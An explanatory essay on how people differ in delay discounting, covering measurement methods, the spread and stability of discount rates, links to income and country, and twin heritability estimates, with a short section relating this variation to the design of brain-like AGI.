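# Differences between people in delay discounting, and what they imply for a brain-like AGI

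## What delay discounting is and how it is measured

Delay discounting is the decline in a reward's present value as the wait for it gets longer. Most people value $80 promised next month less than $80 now, and $80 promised next year less still. Psychologists developed ways to measure this decline in rats and pigeons, then used them with people. Economists study much the same thing as "time preference", and some authors call it "temporal discounting". People differ in how steeply a reward's value falls with delay.

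Offered a choice between $54 today and $80 in 30 days, some people take the $54 and others wait. Almost everyone will wait if the immediate sum is low enough, and almost nobody will if it is close enough to $80. An experimenter can keep the $80 fixed and vary the immediate sum to find the amount at which a person has no preference between the two rewards. This amount is the person's indifference point for that reward and that delay. If it is $54, $80 in 30 days is worth $54 to this person now, so the delay has removed about a third of the value. Indifference points at several delays form a curve, and most of the research is about its shape and steepness.

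### Two formulas

Psychologists mostly describe the curve with a hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of the reward, A its amount and D the delay. The discount rate k measures how steeply the person discounts. At k = 0, delay does not reduce the reward's value, and a higher k means less patience. For the person above, 54 = 80 / (1 + 30k), which gives a k of about 0.016 per day.

The classical model in economics uses an exponential curve instead:

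V = A·γ^D

Here γ, the discount factor, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each day of delay. An exponential discounter therefore loses the same proportion of value every day. Under hyperbolic discounting, the proportional loss per day is k / (1 + kD), which shrinks as the delay lengthens. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI program learns from rewards by trial and error, normally uses exponential discounting, with steps in place of days.

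That difference affects plans. Suppose two people, one with a hyperbolic curve and one with an exponential curve, are offered the same two rewards, and both would choose the $54 if it were available today. Both rewards are then delayed by another 60 days.

| Reward | Value with a hyperbola, k = 0.03 per day | Value with an exponential, γ = 0.98 per day |
|---|---|---|
| $54 today | $54.00 | $54.00 |
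| $80 in 30 days | $42.11 | $43.64 |
| $54 in 60 days | $19.29 | $16.07 |
| $80 in 90 days | $21.62 | $12.98 |

From 60 days away, the hyperbolic discounter prefers the $80 and intends to wait for it. The two values cross when the $54 is about 29 days off, and from then on the discounter prefers the $54. The exponential discounter prefers the $54 throughout, because the ratio of the $80's value to the $54's is always (80/54)·γ^30, or 0.81, however far off the first reward is. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) gives the general result that, if the discount curve depends only on how far off a reward is and not on the calendar date, the exponential is the only curve that never produces such reversals. Economists who want reversals in a tractable model often use the quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ form, which multiplies the value of every delayed reward by a constant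 β below 1 and then discounts exponentially with a factor δ per period.

The hyperbola usually describes people's choices better. Bickel, Odum and Madden (1999), in *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking*, fitted both curves to the choices of current, former and never-smokers, and the hyperbola was the better fit in 74 of 89 comparisons. Green, Myerson and McFadden (1997), in *Rate of temporal discounting decreases with amount of reward*, found that hyperbolas accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in present value for delayed sums from $100 to $100,000. They also found that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. So k depends on both the person and the size of the reward, and two studies that use different sums may report different rates for the same people.

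A good hyperbolic fit is limited evidence for preference reversals, because an average over many exponentials can also look like a hyperbola. Cohen and colleagues also describe work by Kable and Glimcher, who gave people choices between two rewards. The best fit was a hyperbola that starts at the date of the earlier reward, even when that date is in the future. In that model, the comparison above is always between $54 and $80 / (1 + 30k), so the preference never reverses.

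### The half-value delay

A k of 0.016 is hard to grasp intuitively. *Quantitative Models of Discounting* (2024), a textbook chapter on the statistics of the field, recommends a more readable number, the delay at which a reward has lost half its value. Under the hyperbola this half-value delay is 1/k, because at D = 1/k the formula becomes A/2. For the person who is indifferent between $54 today and $80 in 30 days, it is about 62 days, so $80 in 62 days is worth $40 now. The reward falls to a third of its full amount after two half-value delays and to a quarter after three, whereas a radioactive substance falls to a quarter after two half-lives.

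The half-value delay also shows that k has a unit. A rate of 0.016 per day is the same as about 0.48 per 30-day month or 5.8 per year. *Delay Discounting k is Not a Unitless Metric* reports that the vast majority of studies omit the unit, which can cause mistakes when comparing k across studies or sessions. Every k below is per day.

### How researchers obtain k

In the animal experiments, the animals actually waited for their rewards. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (Wang and Monterosso, 2025) describes the typical design, in which a rat learns that one lever yields a food pellet immediately and another yields two pellets after three seconds, and then chooses between them when both levers are presented together. Human tasks mostly describe the delays in words and numbers instead, and these delays are far too long to sit through in a laboratory.

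Adjusting-amount tasks estimate indifference points directly. The computer keeps the later reward constant, say at $1,000, and raises or lowers the immediate sum after each answer until the participant is close to indifferent. It then repeats this at other delays, commonly from a day or a week up to 25 years. The analyst fits the hyperbola to these points by least squares, choosing the k that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the curve. *Quantitative Models of Discounting* applies this method to a sample of 106 people. The first participant's best-fitting k is 0.0007, a half-value delay of 1,418 days, or nearly four years.

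That participant's answers are also inconsistent. They show a sharp loss of value at one day and almost none at one week, which no sensible discount curve allows. A common screening rule, from Johnson and Bickel, flags anyone whose indifference point rises from one delay to the next by more than 20 per cent of the larger reward, or whose last point is not at least 10 per cent of that reward below the first. Inattention can produce such a pattern, as can a single mistake early in an adjusting sequence or a medical bill due next week that the experimenter doesn't know about.

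The Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ) is quicker, with 27 preset choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Its standard reference is Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*. Each item has its own k at which a person would be indifferent, equal to the difference between the two sums divided by the product of the smaller sum and the delay. A person who takes the money today has a k above that value, and a person who waits has a k below it. The items fall on nine levels of k, with a small, a medium and a large reward at each. The table shows the small-reward item for each level, taken from PhenX Toolkit's *Delayed Reward Discounting (Monetary-Choice Questionnaire)*, along with the half-value delay.

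| Choice | k at indifference (per day) | Half-value delay |
|---|---|---|
| $34 today or $35 in 186 days | 0.00016 | 17 years |
| $28 today or $30 in 179 days | 0.0004 | 6.9 years |
| $22 today or $25 in 136 days | 0.001 | 2.7 years |
| $25 today or $30 in 80 days | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| $19 today or $25 in 53 days | 0.006 | 168 days |
| $24 today or $35 in 29 days | 0.016 | 63 days |
| $14 today or $25 in 19 days | 0.041 | 24 days |
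| $15 today or $35 in 13 days | 0.10 | 10 days |
| $11 today or $30 in 7 days | 0.25 | 4 days |

The scorer finds where on this ladder a person switches from taking the immediate sum to waiting. *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, the guide to the beezdiscounting software package, describes a sample respondent who takes the immediate sum on every item up to the 0.016 level and on two of the three items at 0.041, then waits on everything above. The estimate of k is the geometric mean of the levels on either side of the switch, 0.041 and 0.10, or about 0.065, which gives a half-value delay of 15 days. One of the 27 answers is inconsistent with that k, so the consistency score is 26/27, or 0.96. CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)* explains that when answers are more scattered, the scorer picks the k that is consistent with the most choices. An alternative method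 fits a logistic regression to all the answers at once and takes k from the ratio of two coefficients, but inconsistent answers can make that k negative. The PhenX protocol reports a correlation of 0.82 between the MCQ and computer-based methods.

The questionnaire's k values run from 0.00016 to 0.25, which correspond to half-value delays of 17 years and 4 days. Its items set this range, so it doesn't show how widely people vary. Someone who always waits is scored at the bottom value and someone who never waits at the top, even if their true rates lie far outside the range. In the 106-person sample, which used indifference points and so had no such limits, nine people had a k above 0.25 and five had one below 0.00016. The PhenX protocol warns that the questionnaire fails to separate very impulsive people from one another. For that reason, *Temporal distortion may mediate the association between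 problematic mobile gaming and delay* used an extended version with nine more items and rates up to 4.0, a half-value delay of six hours. At the patient end, the problem is that no item offers a delay longer than 186 days, over which a reward loses only 3 per cent of its value for a person with a k of 0.00016. The 17-year half-value delay is therefore extrapolated from choices about the next six months.

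### Why the analysis uses ln k

Values of k are strongly skewed across people, because k cannot fall below zero and most values are small, but a few are very large. In the same sample, the plain average of k is about 0.12, which corresponds to a half-value delay of eight days, but three of the 106 people account for roughly three-fifths of the sum of all k values. Researchers therefore work with ln k, the natural logarithm of k, whose distribution is much closer to the bell shape that standard statistical tests assume. The average ln k in the sample is −4.90, which converts back to a k of 0.0074 and a half-value delay of 135 days. These figures describe a typical participant far better than the plain average does.

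Logarithms also turn ratios into differences, so going from a k of 0.001 to 0.0025 is the same distance on the ln k scale as going from 0.1 to 0.25. Each level of k in the MCQ is about two and a half times the one before, so the levels are roughly evenly spaced on this scale. Changing the unit of delay from days to months adds the same constant to everyone's ln k, which leaves the differences between people within a study unchanged.

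Some researchers avoid having to decide whether the hyperbola is right by using a measure that assumes no formula. They plot a person's indifference points against delay, join them with straight lines and calculate the area under the curve, which is smaller the more steeply the person discounts. However, the area does not distinguish a sensible pattern from a senseless one. A line that falls steadily with delay encloses the same area as its mirror image, which rises steadily. The longest delays also dominate the result, because the gap between five years and 25 is much wider than the gap between a day and a week. Plotting against the logarithm of delay gives the short delays more weight but produces a different score, and *Quantitative Models of Discounting* reports that there is no theory for deciding which is correct. With the MCQ, the simplest formula-free score is the share of choices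 for the later reward. In *Addictive use of digital devices in young children*, which used a German translation, that share correlated at −0.98 with ln k, so for this questionnaire the choice of score hardly matters.

### Real money, imaginary money and what the tasks miss

Some studies pay real rewards, and others only ask people to imagine them. Kirby and colleagues gave each participant a one-in-six chance of winning the reward they had chosen on one randomly selected trial. This keeps the cost down, and because participants don't know in advance which trial will count, a careless answer on any trial could cost them money. Hypothetical tasks lack that incentive, but they can use rewards and delays that no laboratory could deliver, such as $100,000 or 25 years. According to the PhenX protocol, considerable evidence shows that the two procedures give very similar results. Direct comparisons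 can only cover sums and delays that researchers are willing to fund.

Cohen and colleagues raise a deeper problem with both. Theories of time preference are about when people enjoy things, which can differ from when they are paid. A person with savings or a credit card can choose the later payment and still spend today. Someone who turns down $80 in 30 days for $54 now gives up a 48 per cent return in a month. If they could borrow at any ordinary rate, they would do better to wait for the $80 and borrow in the meantime, however impatient they were. Choices about money must therefore also reflect a shortage of cash, doubts about whether the payment will arrive, or rules of thumb for comparing numbers. Cohen and colleagues report that measures of time preference almost always explain less than 5 per cent of the differences between people in real behaviour that trades the present against the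 future. They do not expect better methods to raise this figure much, because so much else affects such behaviour.

Wang and Monterosso consider the task a useful model, but add that everyday decisions rarely come with exact amounts and dates. An afternoon snack, for example, brings a few minutes of pleasure, less appetite at dinner and a tiny effect on health spread over decades. A score from a money task is thus a rough indicator of general patience, though most research on how people differ in delay discounting uses it.

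### From a group difference to a ratio of rates

Studies that compare groups usually report Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within groups. This makes results from different tasks comparable, but it doesn't show how much less patient one group is than the other. When the analysis uses ln k, and ln k has a standard deviation of s within groups, the group means of ln k differ by d·s. A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the typical k in one group is e^(d·s) times the typical k in the other.

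If s is 1.5 and d is 0.6, values chosen only for illustration, then d·s is 0.9 and the less patient group's k is about 2.5 times as high, a difference of one level on the MCQ ladder. If the half-value delay is 100 days in the more patient group, it is about 41 days in the other. The ratio depends heavily on s. With d still at 0.6, it is 1.8 if s is 1 and 4.8 if s is 2.6, which is roughly its value in the 106-person sample. Even when the ratio is 2.5, the groups can overlap substantially. With bell-shaped distributions and a d of 0.6, about 27 per cent of the less patient group would be more patient than the average member of the other.

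Among the 54 smokers and 52 non-smokers in that sample, ln k averaged −4.67 and −5.15 respectively, so the smokers' typical rate was about 1.6 times as high. The 95 per cent confidence interval converts in the same way, to a ratio between 0.6 and 4.4, so the data are compatible with no difference. Kirby and colleagues found that heroin users' rates were on average twice those of controls. With an s of 1.5, a doubling corresponds to a d of only about 0.46.

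### Brain-like AGI

Ratios of this kind also interest some people who think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of AGI that learns and is motivated according to the same broad principles as the human brain. An essay in Asterisk describes how the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and the striatum, starts out with almost nothing useful and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns to pursue. Byrnes expects AI developers to arrive at a design of this type, though many researchers disagree and think that large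 language models can reach AGI without it. For anyone who shares his expectation, humans are the nearest thing to a test population, because billions of human brains share one design with somewhat different settings. If small differences in those settings make one person's half-value delay many times another's, a developer who copied the design only approximately could end up with a machine far more or far less patient than intended. The variation among people is much weaker evidence about what the settings do if it comes mostly from upbringing, circumstances or measurement error.

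## How widely people differ and how steady each person's rate is

### The spread of ln k

Some ordinary adults have half-value delays of a few weeks, and others of several years. *Learning From Loss After Risk*, a study of foraging and risk, included a money task with imaginary sums of up to $10. The median ln k was −5.26 (a k of 0.0052, or a half-value delay of 192 days), and the standard deviation was 2.05. The half-value delay is 25 days at one standard deviation above the median (ln k of −3.21) and about four years at one standard deviation below it (ln k of −7.31). The 106 smokers and non-smokers described earlier differ even more, with a standard deviation in ln k of about 2.6.

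| Sample | Half-value delay, one SD more patient | Typical person | One SD less patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning From Loss After Risk* | 4.1 years | 192 days | 25 days |
| 106 smokers and non-smokers | 5.0 years | 135 days | 10 days |

If ln k is bell-shaped, about one person in six falls beyond each outer column. Between those columns, k differs by a factor of 60 in the first sample and about 180 in the second. *Age-dependent effects in the association between monetary delay discounting* reports a larger survey of 1,332 adults, whose ln k was roughly bell-shaped. The steepest-discounting fifth began at a k of 0.064, at which a reward loses half its value after a 16-day delay. The average and spread of the 106-person sample imply almost the same cut-off.

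Other tasks give a narrower range. Arfer and Luhmann (2017), in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, tested 181 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Two of their tests estimated how much of its value a reward keeps over one month. The least patient quarter of people had estimates of at most 50 to 59 per cent, depending on the test, and the most patient quarter had estimates of at least 87 or 88 per cent. Under the hyperbola, these quartiles correspond to half-value delays of 30 to 43 days and 200 to 220 days, which would give ln k a standard deviation of only 1.2 to 1.4. Some of this narrowing comes from the tests, because a one-month delay separates very patient people even less well than the MCQ's longer delays do. The choice between these standard deviations affects any ratio of rates calculated from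 a Cohen's d.

### Income, education and country

People with higher incomes tend to be more patient, but the correlation is weak. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) gave 596 American adults an adjusting-amount task with imaginary rewards of $150, $2,500 and $30,000. Among participants aged 35 and over, household income correlated at .27 with the area under the discounting curve, accounting for about 7 per cent of the variance. Below 35 the correlation was .07, too small to distinguish from zero. Wan and colleagues had predicted this because many young adults get money from their parents, so their reported income is a poor guide to how short of money they feel.

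The evidence on education is less consistent. In *Age-dependent effects in the association between monetary delay discounting*, 28 per cent of the fifth of participants who discounted most steeply had not gone beyond high school, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Wan and colleagues found a correlation of only .08 between years of education and patience in the over-35s they tested, which could again be due to chance.

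None of these correlations shows what causes what. A shortage of money can make an early payment more useful, but impatient people may also leave school sooner or earn less. *Adapting temporal preference to scarcity* gives some support to the first explanation. Its 1,145 American participants took the MCQ in the last week of March 2020, and those who reported that COVID-19 had hurt their income more discounted more steeply. But people in insecure jobs may already have been less patient before the pandemic.

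The main source for comparisons between countries is the Global Preference Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*). Each participant made five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months, with each answer determining the next offer. The researchers scaled the sums to each country's median household income and told people to assume no inflation. These choices make up 71 per cent of the weight in the patience score, and people's own ratings of their willingness to wait make up the rest.

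Average patience was 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean in the United States, Canada and Australia together, and 0.49 above in Western Europe. It was 0.21 below the mean in South America and 0.16 below in sub-Saharan Africa. People in richer countries were more patient on average. Even so, country of residence accounted for only 13.5 per cent of the variation in patience, and the rest was between people in the same country. If scores followed a bell curve, roughly one South American in six would be more patient than the average person in the United States, Canada and Australia. Within countries, patient people were more likely to save, had more education and rated themselves better at mathematics.

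### Keeping one's rank and keeping the same average

Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023) distinguish relative from absolute stability of discount rates in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*. Relative stability means that people keep their rank in the group, and researchers measure it by correlating scores from two occasions. Absolute stability means that the group's average stays the same. A group can have either without the other. If everyone's k doubled between two tests, each ln k would rise by 0.69 and the correlation would be perfect, though the whole group had become less patient. If half the group became more patient and the other half became less patient by the same amount, the average would stay the same, but many people would change rank.

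In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*, Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024) pooled 39 samples that had taken a test of delay discounting, or of probability discounting (the loss of value as a reward becomes less certain), more than once. The average correlation between occasions was .67, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .62 to .72. The average change was 0.05 of the standard deviation of individual changes, which they could not distinguish from zero. A group's average discounting therefore stays about the same from one test to the next, although a fair number of people change rank within the group.

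The best result for a single test comes from Strickland, Gelino and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal reliability and stability of delay discounting*. They recruited 680 people online and gave them the MCQ about every three months for two years. Correlations between any two rounds ranged from .78 to .86 and averaged .83, and the average level again hardly changed. Among the earlier studies that Arfer and Luhmann cite, Kirby found a correlation of .71 in ln k over a year, and Beck and Triplett found .64 over six weeks.

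People's choices still shift over time when the payments are real. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger followed about 1,400 people over two years, using choices that could pay out. The group's average discounting was the same at the end. The correlation between individuals' earlier and later discounting was high for this kind of study, but some people's choices changed, and tax records did not help explain whose. Arfer and Luhmann report, from Meier and Sprenger's work, that people who faced the identical choice a year apart gave the same answer 73 per cent of the time.

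*Long-term test-retest reliability of delayed reward discounting in adolescents* (2015) describes two groups of teenagers who took a computer test twice, two years apart. The correlation between the two tests was .67 for the 126 who started at 16 and .76 for the 111 who started at 18. Average discounting fell modestly, so the teenagers became more patient as a group but largely kept their order relative to one another.

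Even with a correlation of .67, a person's k can change a lot between tests. If ln k has a standard deviation of 2.05 on both occasions, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.7. For about a third of people, the second k is then either more than five times the first or less than a fifth of it. With the correlation of .83 from the quarterly study, the factor is 3.3 instead of five. A single test can place someone in the patient or impatient part of a population, but it cannot establish whether their half-value delay is, say, 60 days or 120.

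### Why the retest figures differ

Gelino and colleagues found that reliability was highest for delay discounting rather than probability discounting, for adults, for money, and for retests within a month. A shorter interval leaves less time for a person's circumstances or preferences to change. But the interval can't explain all the differences in reliability between studies, since the MCQ's correlations over two years are higher than those Beck and Triplett found over six weeks.

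Another reason is who takes the test. A reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that comes from steady differences between people:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

A test's reliability depends on how much the people taking it differ. If a test's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 on the ln k scale, its reliability is .67 in a population whose true rates have a standard deviation of 1.7. In a more uniform group, with a true standard deviation of 1.0, its reliability falls to .41, even though it measures each person just as well. Bruder, Scharer and Peters (2021), in *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, cite this problem as a reason why many laboratory tasks that work well in experiments rank individuals poorly. Escobar and colleagues tested 23 students in Mexico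 City, after excluding anyone at more than low risk of substance use problems to make the group more alike. They found only moderate relative stability, as one would expect after such screening. A large online sample, like the one that took the MCQ for two years, is likely to contain a wider range of people.

Repetition may also raise the MCQ's retest correlation. Its items are the same every time, so a participant who remembers a rule such as "wait if it's less than a month" can apply it again. This raises the correlation even if the rule doesn't reflect how much the person values the future. In one of Arfer and Luhmann's own tests, people typed in the sum that would make them indifferent. Scores agreed best when people repeated the test immediately, and Arfer and Luhmann suspected that they were reusing a strategy.

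Delay discounting is one of the steadier laboratory measures. Bruder and colleagues report that in a comparison by Enkavi and co-workers, the discount rate k had a reliability of .65, the highest of the behavioural tasks and about as high as that of the questionnaires. In their own experiment, 34 people made money choices in a virtual café, a virtual casino and an ordinary laboratory on different days, and the reliability of ln k was good to excellent.

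A person's score could stay steady because of a fixed setting in the brain, or because their income, job and family stay fairly steady. Retests cannot separate these causes. Genetic studies can go further. In the largest, *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025), common genetic variants accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in MCQ scores.

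### What measurement error does to the numbers

Random error makes people look more different from one another than they are. If the reliability is .67, the true standard deviation is the observed one multiplied by the square root of .67, or 0.82, so the 2.05 in the table above becomes 1.68. The half-value delay then drops from 4.1 years to 2.8 at one standard deviation to the patient side of the median, and rises from 25 days to 36 at one standard deviation to the impatient side. Between those two points k differs by a factor of about 29 instead of 60, which is still a very large range. These figures are approximate because the reliability comes from other samples.

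Error has the opposite effect on correlations and pulls them toward zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

For example, the observed correlation between income and patience was .27. If the patience score has a reliability of .67 and people report their income perfectly, the true correlation is .27 / 0.82, or .33, and income accounts for 11 per cent of the variance in patience rather than 7. Wan and colleagues averaged three discounting curves per person, which probably makes their score more reliable than that, so .33 is likely to be a little high. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is not the case if some people click through both without reading.

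The country comparison needs a similar adjustment. Random errors in individual scores mostly cancel out in an average over 1,000 people, so nearly all the error in the Global Preference Survey counts as variation within countries. If the survey's patience score also had a reliability of .67, differences between countries would account for about 20 per cent of the true variation instead of 13.5 per cent, and most of the variation would still be within countries.

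### Whether the steady score measures patience in general

If people had one general level of patience across situations, those who discount money steeply should also report poor self-control. Kókai, Ó Ceallaigh and colleagues (2026) tested this on 8,453 Dutch adults in *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other*. Participants filled in five questionnaires on self-control, persistence, delaying gratification, impulsiveness and risk-taking. They also chose between €160 in a week and a smaller sum now, and between €160 in two weeks and a smaller sum in one week. The researchers used these choices to calculate the β and δ of the quasi-hyperbolic model.

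Four of the five questionnaires, all but the one on risk-taking, correlated with one another at .44 to .57. None of the five correlated at more than .05 with δ or with β, which many economists treat as the measure of self-control. That includes the Delaying Gratification Inventory, whose questions are directly about waiting and giving things up. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, put the discounting measures on one factor and the four related questionnaires on another. The two factors correlated at .045. Measurement error can't account for a gap this large, because with reliabilities of about .7 for both kinds of measure, a correlation of .05 corrects to only .07.

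The study's design limits this conclusion because every choice involved a one-week wait, and people with very different half-value delays may answer alike over a week. About a quarter of the participants had no usable discounting data, so the researchers filled in estimates, but the results were much the same for the 5,988 people with complete answers. Replacing β and δ with a hyperbolic k also changed little, though that k came from the same one-week choices.

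A study with longer delays found only a slightly closer link to other traits. Ye and Liang (2026), in *Relative contributions of personality, psychosocial functioning, and executive cognition to individual differences*, used data on 1,193 young American adults to try to predict the area under each person's discounting curve for $200. Their predictors were age, gender, the five main personality traits, measures of well-being and stress, and six cognitive tests. In 240 people held back for testing, the best model accounted for 5 per cent of the variation. A more flexible model accounted for 53 per cent in the people it was fitted to, but nearly all of that came from fitting chance patterns. In cross-validation, where it had to predict people left out of the fitting, it accounted for about 5 per cent.

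People who discount one kind of reward steeply tend to discount others steeply too, according to *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* (Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer, 2024). The paper reviews experiments in which people choose between amounts of food, drugs or sexual outcomes instead of money. People discount all of these more steeply than money, even when the experimenter matches them for value. In one comparison, pizza and alcohol lost value at similar rates, and both lost it faster than their dollar equivalent. So a person's k differs between money and food, although their rank relative to other people carries over to some extent. Part of the consistency in rank may come from the shared format, since a participant who uses a rule of thumb for dollars in 30 days can use it for pizzas in 30 days.

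Discounting tests are poor at predicting decisions outside the laboratory. Arfer and Luhmann asked their 181 participants about tobacco, exercise, diet, flossing, savings, gambling and credit-card payments. The tests accounted for between 0.1 and 8.4 per cent of the variation in each, which is typical of such studies. When they fitted their models to nine-tenths of the sample at a time and predicted the remaining tenth, the tests were almost useless. For tobacco, guessing the more common answer for everyone was right 76 per cent of the time, and predictions from the three types of test were right 75 or 76 per cent of the time. They then used a different discounting measure and 40 behaviours in a national survey of 7,127 people. Many of the associations were statistically significant, but the predictions were again poor.

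This is a strict standard, and a real influence can fail it. If 14 per cent of the more patient half of a population smoke and 34 per cent of the less patient half do, the best guess for every person is still "non-smoker". Knowing people's patience therefore adds no correct guesses, even though the smoking rate is more than twice as high in the less patient half. The test's failure to predict what one person will do doesn't show that it is unrelated to behaviour.

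Defenders of the tests can also point out that single behaviours are noisy. Whether someone flosses depends on their patience, but also on their dentist, gums and parents, and Arfer and Luhmann accept that self-control is only part of the cause of each behaviour they studied. Adding up many behaviours lets the unrelated causes cancel. Suppose patience correlates at .2 with each of ten behaviours, and the behaviours correlate at .1 with one another. Patience then correlates at .46 with their total and accounts for 21 per cent of its variance, compared with 4 per cent for each behaviour alone.

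That argument is weakened by the Dutch study, in which other measures predicted the same behaviours better. All the effects were small, but three of the self-control questionnaires were related in the expected direction to all seven health measures, whereas δ was related to three and β to one. Body mass index, which clinic staff had measured, was 0.8 points lower for each standard deviation on the Delaying Gratification Inventory, but differed by 0.1 for each standard deviation on the discounting factor. Noise in body weight affects both comparisons equally, so the weakness must lie in the discounting measure. Either a one-week wait for €160 reveals too little about a person's patience, or patience about money has little to do with what people eat.

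## Twin studies and genome scans

Researchers study how much genes explain differences in delay discounting by comparing relatives who share different amounts of DNA, or by looking for DNA variants associated with steeper discounting. Both methods estimate heritability, the share of the variation between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Estimates for delay discounting range from 0 to 62 per cent.

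### How the twin method works

Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in their discounting than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason.

Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, describe the standard model, which divides the variance in a trait into three shares that add up to 1:

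- A is the share from additive genetic effects, where each copy of a variant adds a fixed amount.
- C is the share from the common environment, which covers whatever makes twins alike because they grew up together, such as their home and neighbourhood.
- E is the share from everything that makes twins differ, including illnesses, life events and errors of measurement.

Identical twins have A and C in common. Fraternal twins have C and half of A in common. The correlations within pairs should therefore be:

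r_MZ = A + C

r_DZ = A/2 + C

MZ stands for monozygotic (identical) and DZ for dizygotic (fraternal). Falconer's formula is A = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ), or twice the difference between the two correlations. The same equations give C = 2r_DZ − r_MZ and E = 1 − r_MZ.

Falconer's formula can fail with real data. In one sample of 514 same-sex twins, averaging nearly nine years old, children chose between a smaller sum now and €10 later. The area under the discounting curve correlated at .27 in identical pairs and .02 in fraternal pairs. The formula gives a genetic share of .50, which is impossible under the model, because identical twins share all their genes and would then correlate at .50 or more. It also gives the common environment an impossible share of −.23.

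The researchers' statistical model does not allow negative shares, so it sets C to zero. A would then have to be .27 to match the identical twins' correlation and .04 to match the fraternal twins'. The best fit is .23, which is much closer to .27 because there were more identical pairs and because the fraternal correlation depends on only half of A. The model therefore attributes 23 per cent of the variance to genes and 77 per cent to E.

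Chance is probably the main reason for the odd pair of correlations. With about 140 identical and 115 fraternal pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval around Falconer's .50 runs from about .02 to .98. Another possible reason is genetic dominance, where two copies of a variant do not have exactly twice the effect of one. Fraternal twins share only a quarter of the variance from dominance, so they resemble each other less than the additive model predicts. Even if all the genetic effects came from dominance, the fraternal correlation would be about .07, and genes could still account for no more than .27 of the variance.

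Measurement error also lowers these heritability estimates, because it counts towards E. If the scores have a reliability of .67 and a heritability of 23 per cent, the heritability of the stable differences between people would be about 34 per cent.

The method also assumes that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, and this makes their discounting more alike, the formula counts the effect as genetic. Among the Australian twins whom Kettlewell and colleagues tested, identical twins had lived together for 22.4 years on average and fraternal twins for 20.4. However, pairs who had lived together longer were hardly more similar in their choices between earlier and later money, as the correlations between years together and the difference within a pair were all between −.05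 and 0. This gives the assumption some support, though time spent living together is only one part of a shared environment.

### The estimates and how far they disagree

*Heritability of delay discounting in adolescence* (Anokhin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first heritability estimate from human twins. Twelve-year-olds chose between $7 immediately and $10 in seven days, for real money. Heritability was 30 per cent, rising to 51 per cent when the twins chose again at 14. The same genetic factors seemed to influence the choice at both ages. *The genetics of impulsivity* (Anokhin, Grant and colleagues, 2015) used a much longer test with imaginary money, and heritability reached 62 per cent at age 18. Kettlewell and colleagues summarize these studies alongside five by other groups. The table includes three of those five, led by Sparks, Cesarini and Hübler.

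| Study | Measure | Identical / fraternal pairs | Age | Genetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anokhin, 2011 | $7 today or $10 in a week, real | 169 / 203 | 12 | 30% |
| Anokhin, 2011 | The same choice | 606 individuals | 14 | 51% |
| Anokhin, 2015 | 138 choices between a sum now and $100 later, imaginary | about 110 / 125 | 18 | 62% |
| Sparks, 2014 | $7 today or $10 in a week, real | 239 / 159 | 17 | 37% |
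| Cesarini, 2012 | Three choices between money today and more in a week, imaginary | 1,150 / 2,362 | 51 to 66 | 18% |
| Hübler, 2018 | "Would you describe yourself as a patient or impatient person?" | 703 / 775 | 17 on average | 0% |

Hübler's study is the only one in the table that used a self-rating of patience. In Kettlewell and colleagues' summary, the shared environment accounted for 23 per cent of the variance in that rating and E for the other 77. Self-ratings of patience barely correlate with choices about money, so this result is weak evidence about the heritability of discounting.

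Six of the seven studies used choices about money. Kettlewell and colleagues pooled one estimate from each of four studies (Anokhin's two, Sparks's and Cesarini's), using the age-12 figure from the 2011 study. The average heritability was 38 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 59). Sampling error explained only about 20 per cent of the variation among the four estimates, so the studies were probably not measuring the same quantity. Thorpe and colleagues quote a range of 35 to 62 per cent for twin studies, which leaves out the lower estimates.

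The measures differ greatly in how finely they distinguish people. A person who is indifferent between $7 today and $10 in a week has a k of 0.061, or a half-value delay of 16 days. A single choice between those amounts shows only whether someone's half-value delay is above or below 16 days, so people with half-value delays of 20 days and 20 years would give the same answer. The test with 138 choices distinguishes people much better, which may be one reason it produced the highest heritability. Age could be another, but the oldest twins also took one of the crudest tests, so the effects of age and test precision can't be separated from the data in the table.

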